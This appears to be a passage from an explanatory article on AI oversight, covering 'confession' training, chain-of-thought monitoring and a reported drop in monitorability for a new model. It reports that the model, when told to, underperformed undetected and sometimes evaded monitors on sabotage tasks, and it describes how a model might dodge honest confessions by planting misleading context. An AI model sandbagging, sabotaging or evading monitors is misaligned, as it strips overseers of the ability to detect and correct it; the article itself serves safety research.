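In principle, a judge could compare a confession with the chain of thought without directly rewarding or penalising the reasoning, because the confession score affects only the confession. The same weights produce both, so some indirect effect would still be possible. Barak and colleagues chose not to show their judge the chain of thought. They say that showing it didn't seem to help much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if future models' reasoning became unreadable. Their method also worked when the model answered without any chain of thought.

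Confessions don't yet replace the chain of thought for monitoring. When the researchers gave a monitor the confession instead of the chain of thought, it often did worse, though in some cases the confession helped. Many of these tests measured whether the monitor could tell that a hint had influenced the answer, and a confession isn't designed to reveal that because it reports broken instructions.

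In September 2026, OpenAI described keeping the chain of thought readable for monitors as a core goal of its research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, when it develops and uses such models internally. It also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour during training and before deployment.

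Astra did worse on such measurements than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's description of a "substantial decrease". When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes escaped detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

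Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without producing text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

This makes a method that doesn't depend on readable reasoning more attractive, but a model that can keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought might also keep them out of its confessions. An OpenAI researcher replied that training could make honesty in confessions a reflex. He added that a model might then try to get around that reflex by placing misleading material in its context before the confession. He said researchers don't yet know how to stop this.
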